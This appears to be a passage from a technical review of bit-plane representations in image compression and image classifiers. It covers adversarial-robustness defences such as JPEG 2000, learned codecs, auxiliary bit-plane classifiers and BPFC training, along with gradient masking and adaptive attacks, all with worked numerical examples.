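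Researchers still include truncation in comparisons of defences. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses three-bit images as one of its baselines on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, alongside adversarial training at a budget of 3 levels. At that budget, three-bit rounding leaves 42 of the 256 values (16%) fragile, compared with 44% at the usual budget of 8.

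*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) tests images with 3 to 7 bits, along with five other kinds of preprocessing, on three networks without retraining them. It uses 500 images that all three networks label correctly. Its FGSM attacks don't take the preprocessing into account, so the results don't apply to an attacker who does.

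## Bit planes in image compression

Discarding an image's low bit planes shrinks the file and changes the classifier's input, so compression is one way to measure how much information each plane contains. Many compressed formats discard fine detail, and researchers have tested whether this also removes adversarial perturbations.

### The information in each plane

The entropy of a bit that equals 1 with probability p is

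h(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a bit that never varies. No lossless method can, on average, store data in fewer bits than the data's entropy.

Two planes of 512 by 512 pixels can both be half black and half white but compress to different sizes. For example, one could be plane 7 of a photograph with bright sky above dark ground, and the other could be static. Counting the black and white pixels gives h(0.5) = 1 bit per pixel for both, or 262,144 bits per plane. But pixels in the photograph's plane are easier to predict from their neighbours. If a pixel there differs from the one on its left 2% of the time, recording only the changes takes h(0.02) ≈ 0.14 bits per pixel, or about 37,000 bits, a seventh of the original size. In the static, a pixel differs from its neighbour half the time, so recording the changes still takes 1 bit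 per pixel.

In most photographs, the high bit planes are smooth and the lowest ones look like random noise. Carries make the high planes rougher, because a small change in pixel value, such as from 127 to 128, can flip many bits at once. Compressors that work directly on pixel planes therefore often convert the values to Gray code first, so that consecutive values differ in only one bit.

A measure of information that ignores neighbouring pixels can't make this distinction. Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Lossless Compression and Steganography for Medical Images via Large Language Models*, use such a measure to split medical scans into high and low planes. A fast neural network compresses the high planes. A slower language model compresses the low ones by predicting each bit from those before it. To place the split, they add up planes from the lowest and choose the largest number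 s for which

I(b₀; x) + … + I(bₛ₋₁; x) ≤ (1 − β) · H(x).

H(x) is the entropy of the pixel values, β is a setting, and I(bᵢ; x) is the mutual information between a plane and the image. Mutual information is the uncertainty about one quantity that disappears once the other is known:

I(bᵢ; x) = H(bᵢ) − H(bᵢ | x).

A pixel's value determines all its bits, so the last term is zero and the mutual information equals the plane's own entropy. Low planes have nearly equal numbers of zeros and ones, so they score almost the maximum of 1 bit. Zheng and colleagues say that information increases from the lowest plane to the highest, which is true of visible structure but not of this measure. In practice, the rule depends mainly on the number of planes. If H(x) is 7 bits and β is 0.8, the limit is 1.4 bits, which is enough for only plane 0.

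On a set of chest X-rays, the codec (a method for compressing and decompressing data) needed 2.25 bits per pixel, compared with 2.42 for JPEG XL and 2.77 for JPEG 2000. It took about 25 seconds to decode one image, against 0.13 for JPEG XL. Splitting the planes between two models reduced the size from 4.45 to 4.09 bits per pixel, a modest part of the saving. The codec also hides a message in the low planes, and Zheng and colleagues report that doing so cut the size further, to 3.34 bits. This is hard to explain, because the messages were random and the decoder must recover both message and image exactly, which should make the file longer.

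### Coding from the highest plane down

JPEG 2000 uses bit planes too, but they are planes of transform coefficients instead of pixels. Encoding has four steps:

1. **Transform.** A wavelet transform replaces the pixels with local averages and differences at several scales. The simplest version turns two pixels a and b into (a + b)/2 and a − b. JPEG 2000 uses longer filters.
2. **Quantize.** The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and drops the fraction, which leaves a sign and a whole number.
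3. **Code the planes.** It splits these whole numbers into bit planes and codes them from the highest plane down, block by block. Bits already coded nearby help to predict the next one, and a predictable bit takes up little space.
4. **Stop.** The encoder can end the file at almost any point. The decoder then estimates each coefficient from the planes it has received.

Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, note that JPEG2000's coding stage, Embedded Block Coding with Optimized Truncation, produces a stream that can be decoded at several qualities and resolutions.

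Here are four invented coefficients: 45, −6, 3 and −1. The decoder estimates each coefficient as the midpoint of its remaining possible range, or as zero if it has not yet received a 1 for that coefficient.

| Plane (weight) | Bits received | Decoded values |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (32) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 48, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 (16) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 40, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 (8) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 44, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 (4) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 46, −6, 0, 0 |
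| 1 (2) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 45, −7, 3, 0 |
| 0 (1) | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 45, −6, 3, −1 |

The high planes are mostly zeros because most coefficients are small. The transform also avoids many of the bit changes caused by carries. For example, neighbouring pixels with values 127 and 128 differ in all eight pixel planes, but their difference is −1, which occupies only the lowest coefficient plane.

Removing bit planes from coefficients instead of pixels changes which adversarial perturbations survive. Discarding the k lowest coefficient planes sets every coefficient between −2ᵏ and 2ᵏ to zero. Most coefficients in a photograph cluster near zero, in the middle of this wide bin, so small changes to them disappear. Chen and colleagues found no such cluster among CIFAR-10 pixels.

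The attacker can respond by concentrating the perturbation in a few coefficients. In an 8 by 8 pixel block, changing every pixel by 8 levels gives a total squared change of 64 · 8² = 4,096, which some transforms preserve. With such a transform, if the signs of the pixel changes are random, the total is spread over 64 coefficients, which change by about 8 each. Dropping the lowest five planes would erase nearly all of these changes where the coefficients started near zero. If the signs match the pattern of one coefficient whose weights are all equal in size, that coefficient alone changes by √4,096 = 64 and the perturbation survives. Both attacks change each pixel by the same amount. A map of fragile pixels can't be used to distinguish them, because whether a coefficient crosses a boundary depends on many pixels.

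### Learned codecs and trit planes

Learned codecs replace the wavelet transform with a neural network. The network turns an image into an array of numbers called a latent tensor, and a second network rebuilds the image from it. In *DPICT* (2021), Lee, Jeon and colleagues slice this tensor into planes of ternary digits, or trits, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Each trit divides the remaining range into thirds. If a value is 2 and the starting range is −13 to 13, the first trit places it between −4 and 4, the second between 2 and 4, and the third at 2.

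Trits are used because zero is the most common value and always stays in the middle third, so the decoder rebuilds it correctly from the start. A binary split puts a boundary next to zero, so the decoder gets a nonzero estimate until the last plane arrives. JPEG 2000 avoids this by storing the sign separately. *RD-Optimized Trit-Plane Coding of Deep Compressed Image Latent Tensors* (Jeon, Lee and Kim, 2022) compared the two kinds of slicing on 24 photographs. Trit planes gave better pictures below 0.9 bits per pixel, and bit planes gave marginally better ones above that.

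Within each plane, DPICT sends the most useful trits first. Its ranking divides the expected fall in squared error by the expected cost in bits:

priority = −ΔD / ΔR.

Suppose two integers each lie between −4 and 4. If all nine values are equally likely for the first integer, its next trit takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and lowers the expected squared error from 6.67 to 0.67. Its priority, the error reduction per bit, is therefore 6/1.58 ≈ 3.8. The second integer has a 90% chance of being in the middle third of the range and a 5% chance of being in each outer third, with the values within each third equally likely. Its next trit takes 0.57 bits and lowers the error by 0.9, giving a priority of about 1.6. DPICT therefore sends the less predictable trit first. The decoder can calculate the same ranking from what it has already received, so the file doesn't have to store the order.

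Calculating these priorities one trit at a time took about 28 minutes per image. Jeon and colleagues cut this to 1.1 seconds by calculating them in parallel. But the ranking minimizes only reconstruction error, and a detail that contributes little to that error may still determine which label a classifier assigns.

### Predicting the missing planes

If a network can predict a low plane from the high ones, that plane adds little new information. *A Little Bit More* (Punnappurath and Brown, 2020) trains a separate network for each missing plane. The first network predicts the highest missing plane, and each network's output becomes part of the next one's input, down to plane 0. Treating each plane as a black-and-white picture keeps errors in higher planes from dominating training.

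The table shows typical errors in grey levels, converted from results measured in decibels. It covers 24 photographs originally stored with 8 bits. The middle column is calculated by assuming that pixel values are evenly spread.

| Planes kept | Missing bits set to zero | Middle of each bin | Missing bits predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 9.2 | 5.3 |

Setting the missing bits to zero makes the whole picture too dark, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Prediction still had about two thirds less squared error than using the middle value of each bin.

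On another set of photographs, Punnappurath and Brown report 38.57 decibels after predicting plane 3 from planes 7 to 4. Each wrong bit in plane 3 is an error of exactly 8 levels, so roughly one bit in seven was wrong, compared with one in two for guessing. Once planes 7 to 4 are known, plane 3 therefore adds at most about h(1/7) ≈ 0.6 bits per value.

Truncation thus removes less useful information than the number of discarded planes suggests, since a classifier could infer some of the lost information from the remaining planes. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that reducing CIFAR-10 images to four bits lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. Predicting the discarded planes after an attack would also remove the attacker's changes to those planes, but not any changes that had carried into the high planes.

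### Compression as a defence

Ordinary JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients, and rounds them, using larger steps for fine detail. Researchers hoped this rounding would remove adversarial perturbations. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often reversed small FGSM perturbations but failed on larger ones. According to *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), stronger compression helped up to a point, after which attacks succeeded more often again, possibly because compression artefacts also caused classification errors.

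Aydemir and colleagues tested JPEG 2000, which uses bit planes, on 1,000 ImageNet images with the Inception-v3 network. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent when they compressed the attacked images as far as their software allowed.

| Attack and budget | No compression | JPEG | JPEG 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 5 levels | 22.1 | 47.5 | 63.4 |
| FGSM, 10 levels | 24.4 | 40.0 | 52.3 |
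| FGSM, 20 levels | 26.6 | 37.8 | 42.8 |
| Iterated FGSM, 15 levels | 1.6 | 22.9 | 51.1 |

The JPEG 2000 files were about half the size of the JPEG files, so JPEG 2000's clear lead here may partly reflect that it discarded more. When Aydemir and colleagues matched the two formats for distortion, JPEG 2000 did better in nine of 16 comparisons, JPEG did better in six, and one was a tie. They published no accuracy figures for clean compressed images, so how much the defence lowers accuracy on clean images is unknown.

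The comparison doesn't show that bit-plane coding itself helps. Storing the same coefficients in a different order changes the file size but not the decoded picture, which is all the classifier receives. Only the choice of which bits to discard could affect robustness. The attacks also did not account for the compression. An attacker who did could pass gradients through the wavelet transform, which is linear, and use BPDA for the rounding.

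Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) tested stronger attacks in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, comparing JPEG with two learned codecs, ELIC and HiFiC. ELIC is designed to keep reconstruction error small, while HiFiC is trained to produce pictures that people find realistic. The researchers placed each codec in front of two classifiers, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), and tried five attacks: FGSM, iterated FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which searches for a minimal perturbation. Most tests used Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. Some used 1,000 images from all of ImageNet, where accuracy was lower but the pattern was similar.

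The results below are percentage accuracies on Imagenette under ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. "Through the codec" means the attacker also used the codec's gradients. Without an attack, every combination scored at least 97.5%.

| Codec | ResNet50, codec ignored | ResNet50, through the codec | ViT, codec ignored | ViT, through the codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | – | 0.8 | – |
| JPEG | 98.6 | 21.8 | 64.6 | 3.7 |
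| ELIC | 98.0 | 32.1 | 97.1 | 23.0 |
| HiFiC | 96.3 | 21.6 | 98.4 | 10.0 |

Compression almost completely undid attacks designed without knowledge of it, especially with the learned codecs, but most of that protection disappeared when the attacker differentiated through the codec. The ranking of the codecs also depended on the attack. For ResNet50 at the largest distortion allowed, HiFiC did best under Carlini–Wagner (60%, against 23% for ELIC), but ELIC did best under DeepFool (54%, against 28% for HiFiC). These differences may partly reflect how well each attack was tuned.

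Compressing images repeatedly seemed to protect classifiers from adversarial attacks. Under iterated FGSM at 8/255, ResNet50's accuracy on Imagenette rose from 21% after one round of JPEG to 93% after five and 99% after fifty, even though the attacker used gradients through every round. Seven rounds raised accuracy from 11% to 41% with ELIC and from 16% to 39% with HiFiC.

Much the same team then showed that the gain from repeated JPEG was mainly gradient masking. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, kept up to fifty rounds in the defence but calculated the attack's gradients through fewer. On clean ImageNet images, ResNet50 scored 80.6% without compression, 71.5% after one round of JPEG and 69.9% after fifty. The table gives its accuracy under PGD at 8/255:

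| Rounds in the defence | Rounds in the attack's gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67.9% |
| 50 | 10 | 58.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 43.6% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.5% |
| 0 | 25 | 78.9% |

In the last row, an attack calculated through 25 rounds of JPEG hardly affected a classifier with no defence, because the long chain of approximate gradients had ruined the attack. Fifty rounds of JPEG gave little more protection than one.

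A single pass through a codec can mask gradients too. With Hyperprior, an older learned codec, ResNet50's accuracy was 78.7% both on clean images and under PGD through the codec at 8/255. Replacing the codec's gradients with random noise gave nearly the same result, so those gradients were useless to the attacker. When the researchers trained another network to imitate the codec and used its gradients for the attack, accuracy fell to 0.02%. The same method reduced accuracy to 0.24% with JPEG.

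*Keep It Real* attributes the remaining resistance to realism, which is how closely a codec's output resembles natural photographs, including any detail the codec adds. Part of the evidence comes from CRDR, a learned codec with an adjustable realism setting. Under 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, accuracy was 7.7% at the lowest setting and 19.2% at the highest. Realism also raised clean accuracy from 46.1% to 62.0%, which explains only part of the gain. Räber and colleagues found that the loss was about equally jagged at both settings and concluded that realism doesn't work by masking gradients, though they acknowledge that CRDR masks them to some extent.

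Protection depends heavily on how long the attack runs. At 8/255, the high-realism version of CRDR kept 24.4% accuracy after ten steps of PGD, 10.9% after 50 and 6.5% after 400. Many published comparisons between codecs used only ten steps, so they probably overstate the codecs' robustness. The successful perturbations mostly followed the edges of objects, which suggests that the codec limits where an attacker can usefully make changes but does not prevent the attack.

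A learned codec gives an attacker another network to target. The survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) covers attacks that use a codec's gradients to disrupt the compression itself and attacks that plant hidden triggers in its training data.

Compression also does not add to the protection from adversarial training. Räber and colleagues placed CRDR before eleven of the most robust ImageNet classifiers available, and it lowered the accuracy of every one, on clean images and at every attack budget tested. At 8/255, accuracy fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, with the best classifier dropping from 51.1% to 46.0%. They suggest that the codec discards features these classifiers have learned to use, or that the classifiers are overfitted to uncompressed ImageNet pictures and PGD noise.

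## Classifiers that take bit planes as inputs

Some researchers train a network directly on the separate bit planes, whereas a codec turns its bits back into pixels before the classifier receives the image. A colour image then enters the network as 24 black-and-white maps instead of three grids of numbers. A small perturbation leaves most bits in the high planes unchanged, so the researchers hope it will also preserve most of the network's useful input.

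### Convolution over binary maps

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights over the image and calculates a weighted sum at each position. With a 3 by 3 grid, each sum covers 27 values of an ordinary colour image, or 216 bits once the image is split into planes. A single pixel value x contributes w · x to the ordinary sum. When each plane is a separate channel, it contributes

Σ vᵢ · bᵢ, with i running from 0 to 7.

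The ordinary contribution is linear in x. The bit-plane contribution has a separate weight for each plane, so it can jump at bin boundaries. If v₇ is 1 and the other weights are 0, it depends only on whether the pixel is above mid-grey. If the five lowest weights are 0, it depends only on the truncated pixel.

The layer can also rebuild the original pixel value. Setting vᵢ = 2ⁱ · w makes the sum equal to w · x, so every network that takes pixel values has an exact counterpart that takes planes and has the same adversarial examples. Separating the planes lets a network rely on the high ones without forcing it to. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on clean images, and the low planes contain real texture that can improve that accuracy.

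Separating the planes can even increase the influence of the low planes at first, because training usually starts from random weights of about the same size for every input channel. Plane 0 then counts about as much as plane 7, whereas in a pixel value it counts 1/128 as much. For example, if all eight weights equal 1, the weighted sum is the number of ones in the pixel's binary value, which is seven for a pixel of 127 and one for a pixel of 128.

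### Auxiliary bit-plane classifiers

The main defence of this kind combines the network under attack, called the target model, with auxiliary classifiers that work on bit planes. Liu and Zhou (2020) introduced it in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Learning with Robust Auxiliary Classifiers*, and Liu, Dong and Zhou (2022) published a journal version under the same title. According to a later summary by Luu, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Improvement of Spiking Neural Network with Bit Planes and Color Models*, the system selects the most significant planes.

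Suppose such a system averages the class probabilities from a target model and two bit-plane classifiers. An attack on the target model cuts its probability for the true label to 0.05, but the other two each still give it 0.90. The average is 0.62, so the system still predicts the true label. This works only if the attack does not also fool the bit-plane classifiers.

Liu and Zhou expected it not to, because they had found that successful attacks mainly affect the low-order bits. They argued that convolving over planes instead of colour channels reduces the share of the input that an attack modifies. The journal version uses two metrics for this, the bit-plane perturbation rate and the channel modification rate. The names suggest simple ratios:

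- Bit-plane perturbation rate: flipped bits in a plane, divided by all bits in that plane.
- Channel modification rate: changed values in the network's input channels, divided by all values in those channels.

If pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 255, adding 8 to every pixel changes almost every value in an ordinary colour channel. It flips about 3% of the bits in plane 7 and an average of 23% across all eight planes. Using bit planes instead of colour channels therefore lowers the channel modification rate for the same attack from nearly 100% to 23%.

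But the modification rate ignores the size of each change. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding 8 changes an ordinary channel value by about 0.03, while flipping a bit changes it by 1. The average change per value is therefore 0.03 in the colour channel and 0.23 across the planes. Even in plane 7, the least affected of the high planes, the average is 0.03, the same as in the colour channel. A lower modification rate therefore does not make the perturbation smaller. Truncation similarly concentrates a perturbation without reducing its average size.

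The reported gains on CIFAR-10 are large:

| Version and attack | Target model alone | With bit-plane classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, average over attacks | 8.72% | 85.99% |
| 2022, white-box | 16.23% | 83.53% |
| 2022, black-box | 40.65% | 88.14% |

Liu and Zhou also report that the defence did not lower accuracy on clean images. If its 83.53% held against an attacker with full knowledge of the system, at the usual budget of 8/255, it would beat the 75.28% that Bunzel reports for the most robust adversarially trained model, without the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training.

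For a combined system, however, "white-box" can mean that the attacker knows only the target model, or that the attacker also knows the auxiliary classifiers and the rule for combining them. In the first case, the attack on the auxiliary classifiers is a transfer attack, which coarse-input networks are known to resist fairly well.

The figures suggest that the attacks did not exploit the whole system. The target model's accuracy was 24 percentage points lower under the white-box attack than under the black-box attack, but the combined system's was less than five points lower. Either the attacker ignored the auxiliary classifiers, or slicing the image into planes masked their gradients. The undefended model's accuracy of 16.23% is also high for a white-box test, since PGD usually brings an ordinary CIFAR-10 network close to zero. Some of the attacks were probably weak or had small budgets.

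In *AuxBlocks*, Yu, Yu and Li (2019) proposed a related defence that adds extra outputs to a network and treats them as an ensemble. They note that relying on gradient masking is self-deception if the attacker can find out about the defence. *Defensive Bit Planes*, a defence from 2022, should also be judged by whether it works against an attacker who knows about it.

### An attack through the planes

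An adaptive attack on a bit-plane classifier needs more care than one on truncation. With truncation, BPDA can replace the rounding with the identity function, because a brighter pixel never has a lower truncated value. But the bit in a single plane alternates as brightness rises. In plane 6, it switches on at 64, off at 128 and on again at 192, so neither brightening nor darkening a pixel always turns it on.

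The attacker can get around this by considering whole codes. The network after the slicing step is differentiable, so its gradient gives an estimate gᵢ of how much the loss would rise if the bit in plane i went from 0 to 1. The predicted effect of moving a pixel into a neighbouring bin is

Σ gᵢ · (bᵢ′ − bᵢ),

where bᵢ′ is the new bit. The invented example below assumes that the classifier uses planes 7, 6 and 5, with gradients of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 for all three pixels.

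| Pixel | Current code | Nearest change of bin | New code | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 011 | +3, to 128 | 100 | 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.1 |
| 158 | 100 | +2, to 160 | 101 | 0.4 |
| 66 | 010 | −3, to 63 | 001 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |

The attacker would change the second and third pixels but not the first, then recalculate the gradients and repeat. Against a combined system, the loss would have to include the target model and every auxiliary classifier, so that the attack makes the final decision wrong.

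An attacker can also work without the classifier's gradients. Coutinho and colleagues attacked weightless networks, which have no usable gradients. They used the network's output scores to guide simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. They also trained a differentiable network to imitate the target, then used attacks made for the imitation against the target. They conclude that turning inputs into bits creates regions where small changes have no effect but does not guarantee robustness overall.

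*SymDNN* (Dey, 2022) defends a classifier by cutting each image into small patches and replacing each patch with a representative one learned from clean images. Under BPDA, in what Dey calls a complete white-box setting, it kept 23% accuracy at 8/255 and 42% at 4/255. Dey adds that most defences based on input processing break completely in that setting. A robust accuracy of 83.53% would therefore be exceptional and would need correspondingly strong evidence from adaptive attacks.

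### Binary networks

Bit planes are also common inputs for reasons unrelated to attacks. A binary neural network stores each weight and activation as a single bit, so it can replace multiplication with bit comparisons that take little compute. This suits small devices. The first layer is a problem, however, because pixels have eight bits. Most designs leave that layer at higher precision, but splitting the image into bit planes makes every input binary.

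A layer whose weights can only be −1 or +1 cannot apply the place values (1, 2, 4 and so on) needed to rebuild a pixel from its bit planes. *Input Layer Binarization with Bit-Plane Encoding* (Vorabbi, Maltoni and Santi, 2023) restores them in a first stage that convolves each plane separately, normalizes the results, multiplies those from plane i by 2ⁱ, and adds them up.

If every plane had the same convolution weights and there were no normalization, the total would equal a convolution over the original pixels. But each plane has its own weights and learned scale. The learned scale comes before the multiplication by 2ⁱ, so training could in principle cancel much of the emphasis on high planes.

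Vorabbi and colleagues compared this design with earlier ones on several binary networks. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with the full version before the slash and a reduced version after it. The reduced version uses only the four highest planes, or 16 thermometer thresholds instead of 32. For the ordinary first layer, it keeps the 8-bit pixels but has fewer output channels.

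| First layer | VGG-Small | BiRealNet-18 | ReactNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes fed in directly | 84.5 / 83.6 | 81.8 / 74.9 | 86.0 / 83.7 |
| Thermometer code | 84.2 / 83.8 | 85.2 / 84.7 | 86.6 / 86.5 |
| Planes weighted by 2ⁱ | 85.9 / 85.0 | 87.7 / 86.9 | 89.9 / 88.5 |
| Ordinary 8-bit pixels | 89.2 / 88.3 | 89.1 / 87.4 | 90.6 / 88.8 |

Weighting the planes worked better than feeding them in directly on all three networks, by up to six points in the full version. The low planes seem to matter little. In the weighted design, the smaller version dropped them, had fewer feature maps and skipped the original first layer, yet it lost only 0.8 to 1.4 points across all six networks. Shrinking the ordinary first layer while keeping all eight bits caused a similar loss, so the missing planes may account for little of it.

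How much the low planes help also depends on the task. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the lighter version of the weighted design never lost more than 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, it lost between 0.9 and 1.7 points. Finer distinctions between classes may depend more on low-plane detail, though the difference from CIFAR-10 is small.

Nguyen and Guicquero (2025), in *End-to-end fully-binarized network design*, found that the form of an input code can matter more than the amount of information it carries. They tested input encodings on STL-10, a set of 96 by 96 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. A fully binary VGG-Small network reached 79.95% accuracy with ordinary pixels. It reached 76.40% with an eight-threshold thermometer code and 73.15% with all eight bit planes, although the thermometer code distinguishes only nine levels of brightness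 and bit planes distinguish 256. On a second network, MUXORNet-11, the thermometer code reached 77.43% and bit planes 75.83%.

This is probably because similar brightness levels have similar thermometer codes, whereas carries can make their binary codes very different. Letting the network learn its own thresholds raised the two thermometer results to 77.47% and 78.28%. Nguyen and Guicquero also say that ordinary binary coding is not robust to flipped bits, but they measured only accuracy on unattacked images.

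Vorabbi and colleagues also report clean accuracy, but good clean accuracy from four planes is no evidence of robustness. When only the top four planes are kept, changing a pixel by up to 8 intensity levels can still alter the retained bits for 94% of pixel values. A plane can carry most of the information about a class and still contain enough changeable bits to cause a misclassification.

### Spiking networks

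Spiking neural networks pass information as pulses over a series of time steps. A typical unit adds up incoming pulses until the total reaches a threshold, then sends a pulse and resets to zero. The usual way to turn a photograph into pulses is rate coding, in which each pixel sends pulses at random with a probability that depends on its brightness.

Luu and colleagues fed bit planes to a spiking network as pulses, with one plane per time step and a pulse for each 1. They compared ten steps of rate coding, bit planes alone, and both together. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent, all for a spiking version of ResNet18.

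| Dataset | Rate coding | Planes alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.62 | 97.87 | 98.93 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.83 | 86.66 | 90.19 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 84.39 | 79.87 | 88.48 |
| Imagenette | 72.99 | 48.20 | 78.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.69 | 37.28 | 73.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.57 | 11.28 | 42.15 |

Bit planes alone did almost as well as rate coding on MNIST but far worse on CIFAR-10. The missing place values probably explain much of this difference. A spiking network uses the same weights at every time step, so a pulse from plane 0 has the same strength as one from plane 7. A pixel of 127 sends seven pulses, while a pixel of 128, which is almost equally bright, sends one. MNIST largely avoids the problem because its pixels are mostly near black or white, and black (0) sends no pulses while white (255) sends eight.

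Adding the planes to rate coding improved accuracy on every dataset. Luu and colleagues take this as a sign that the planes contain useful extra information. But the combined input lasts 18 time steps instead of ten and raised processing time on CIFAR-10 by 53%. The planes also give an exact value for each pixel, which ten random steps can only approximate. Running rate coding alone for 18 steps would separate the benefit of the planes from that of a longer input.

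These results don't show which planes helped, because the networks always received all of them together. Luu and colleagues also didn't test any attacks. They cite work on breast cancer images in which removing the noisy low planes before classification raised accuracy. But those images had not been attacked, and noise from a camera or scanner, unlike adversarial noise, is not designed to fool the classifier.

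### Altering planes for privacy

Bit-ViP alters the high planes deliberately. Tanwar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who describe it in *Bit-ViP*, wanted people to be able to train a classifier on a cloud server without letting the server's operator see their images. The user scrambles the images first and sends them with their labels. The procedure, which treats each colour channel separately, has five steps:

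1. Cut the image into blocks, from 5 by 5 up to 40 by 40 pixels.
2. Take planes 7 to 4 of each block and write each plane as the product of two matrices (a QR decomposition).
3. Add random noise to both matrices and multiply them back together.
4. Set each entry of the result to 1 if it is above the plane's average and to 0 otherwise.
5. Recombine the altered planes with the four low ones, and add further noise to every pixel.

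Tanwar and colleagues trained ResNet50 to recognize human activities in frames from two video collections. On HMDB51, which has 51 activities, accuracy fell from 68.7% on the original frames to 52.5% with the smallest blocks and 41.1% with the largest. On UCF101, which has 101 activities, it fell from 79.1% to 71.1% with the smallest blocks and 56.7% with the largest. With conventional scrambling, accuracy was only 11.2% on HMDB51 and 14.0% on UCF101. Larger blocks hide more of the image from a human viewer, so the user can trade accuracy for privacy.

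Tanwar and colleagues chose planes 7 to 4 because, according to earlier work they cite, these hold 93% to 94% of the image's information. That figure closely matches the planes' share of the maximum pixel value, (128 + 64 + 32 + 16) / 255 ≈ 94%, which is the same for every image and doesn't measure how useful a plane is for classification. If the four high planes held nearly all the information about the activity, scrambling them should have damaged recognition more than it did.

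Some of the remaining accuracy may come from planes 3 to 0, which Bit-ViP leaves unchanged until it adds noise at the end. The high planes may also keep some structure, since the scheme never moves a pixel. Training on frames with only the high or only the low planes scrambled would show how much each group contributes.

In Bit-ViP's security tests, the attacker is the server's operator, who tries to recover the original picture. An adversarial example is meant to change the label instead, so scrambling could protect the picture well even if a classifier trained on scrambled frames still mislabels it after a small perturbation.

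## Training a network to agree across bit planes

A classifier given separate bit planes can still rely on the low ones. Bit Plane Feature Consistency (BPFC) changes the training instead of the input. For each training image, the network also processes a coarse copy made from the high planes, and the loss includes a penalty for any difference between the two outputs. The trained network classifies ordinary 8-bit images without a rounding step, so PGD can follow its gradients directly.

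### Making the coarse copy

Addepalli and colleagues make the copy in four steps, where k is the number of planes to discard:

1. Add random noise to each pixel, drawn evenly from −2ᵏ⁻² to 2ᵏ⁻².
2. Set the last k bits to zero.
3. Add half a bin, 2ᵏ⁻¹, so that the value sits in the middle of its bin instead of at the bottom.
4. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 255.

With k = 5, a pixel of 93 receives noise between −8 and 8, which moves it to between 85 and 101. If the noisy value is below 96, truncation gives 64 and the shift of 16 gives 80. If it is 96 or more, truncation gives 96 and the shift gives 112. Reaching 96 takes noise of at least 3, which covers 5 of the 16 units in the noise range, so the pixel becomes 112 with probability 5/16 and 80 with probability 11/16.

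| Pixel | Without noise | With noise | Average with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 88 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 93 | 80 | 80 (11/16) or 112 (5/16) | 90 |
| 96 | 112 | 80 (1/2) or 112 (1/2) | 96 |
| 100 | 112 | 80 (1/4) or 112 (3/4) | 104 |
| 112 | 112 | 112 | 112 |

Without the noise, pixels of 95 and 96 would always become 80 and 112, so a difference of one level would grow to 32. The noise makes the average output rise steadily from 80 to 112 as the pixel goes from 88 to 104. At k = 5, the noise has the same range as the usual attack budget of 8, so the pixels it randomizes are almost exactly the fragile ones.

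If pixel values are evenly spread, a pixel and its coarse version differ by about 10 levels (root mean square) and by at most 24. The coarse image is therefore slightly further from the original than an image attacked with a budget of 8.

The procedure has an odd effect on black and white pixels. On MNIST, Addepalli and colleagues set k to 7, so the noise runs from −32 to 32. Negative noise leaves a black pixel at 0 after clipping, and positive noise moves it to 64. White pixels become 192 or 255 about equally often. The published algorithm therefore gives a digit a speckled background, and training on MNIST resembles training with strong random noise.

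### The penalty and its weight

The loss for an image x with label y and coarse copy q(x) is

L = CE(f(x), y) + λ · ‖g(x) − g(q(x))‖².

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the true label a high probability. The function g gives the network's raw class scores, f gives the probabilities computed from them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the scores for cat, dog and bird are 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 on a picture of a cat, and 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 on the coarse copy. The network gives "cat" a probability of about 93% on the original, so the cross-entropy is 0.08. The squared distance between the two lists of scores is 1² + 0.5² + 0² = 1.25, so with λ = 1 the penalty is much larger than the cross-entropy.

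On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues start λ at 1 and multiply it by 9 every 25 epochs (passes through the training data), up to 729. They start low because the network's function is fairly smooth early in training and because a low starting value improves clean accuracy. On the two simpler datasets, where clean accuracy rises within a few epochs, λ stays fixed at 30 for MNIST and 25 for Fashion-MNIST.

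The size of the increase controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues chose a factor of 9 so that BPFC would match the clean accuracy of PGD training. A factor of 15 gave 75.28% clean accuracy and 40.6% robust accuracy against 50-step PGD. With larger factors, clean accuracy settled near 70% and robust accuracy near 40%, so a heavier penalty alone would not have closed the gap to adversarial training.

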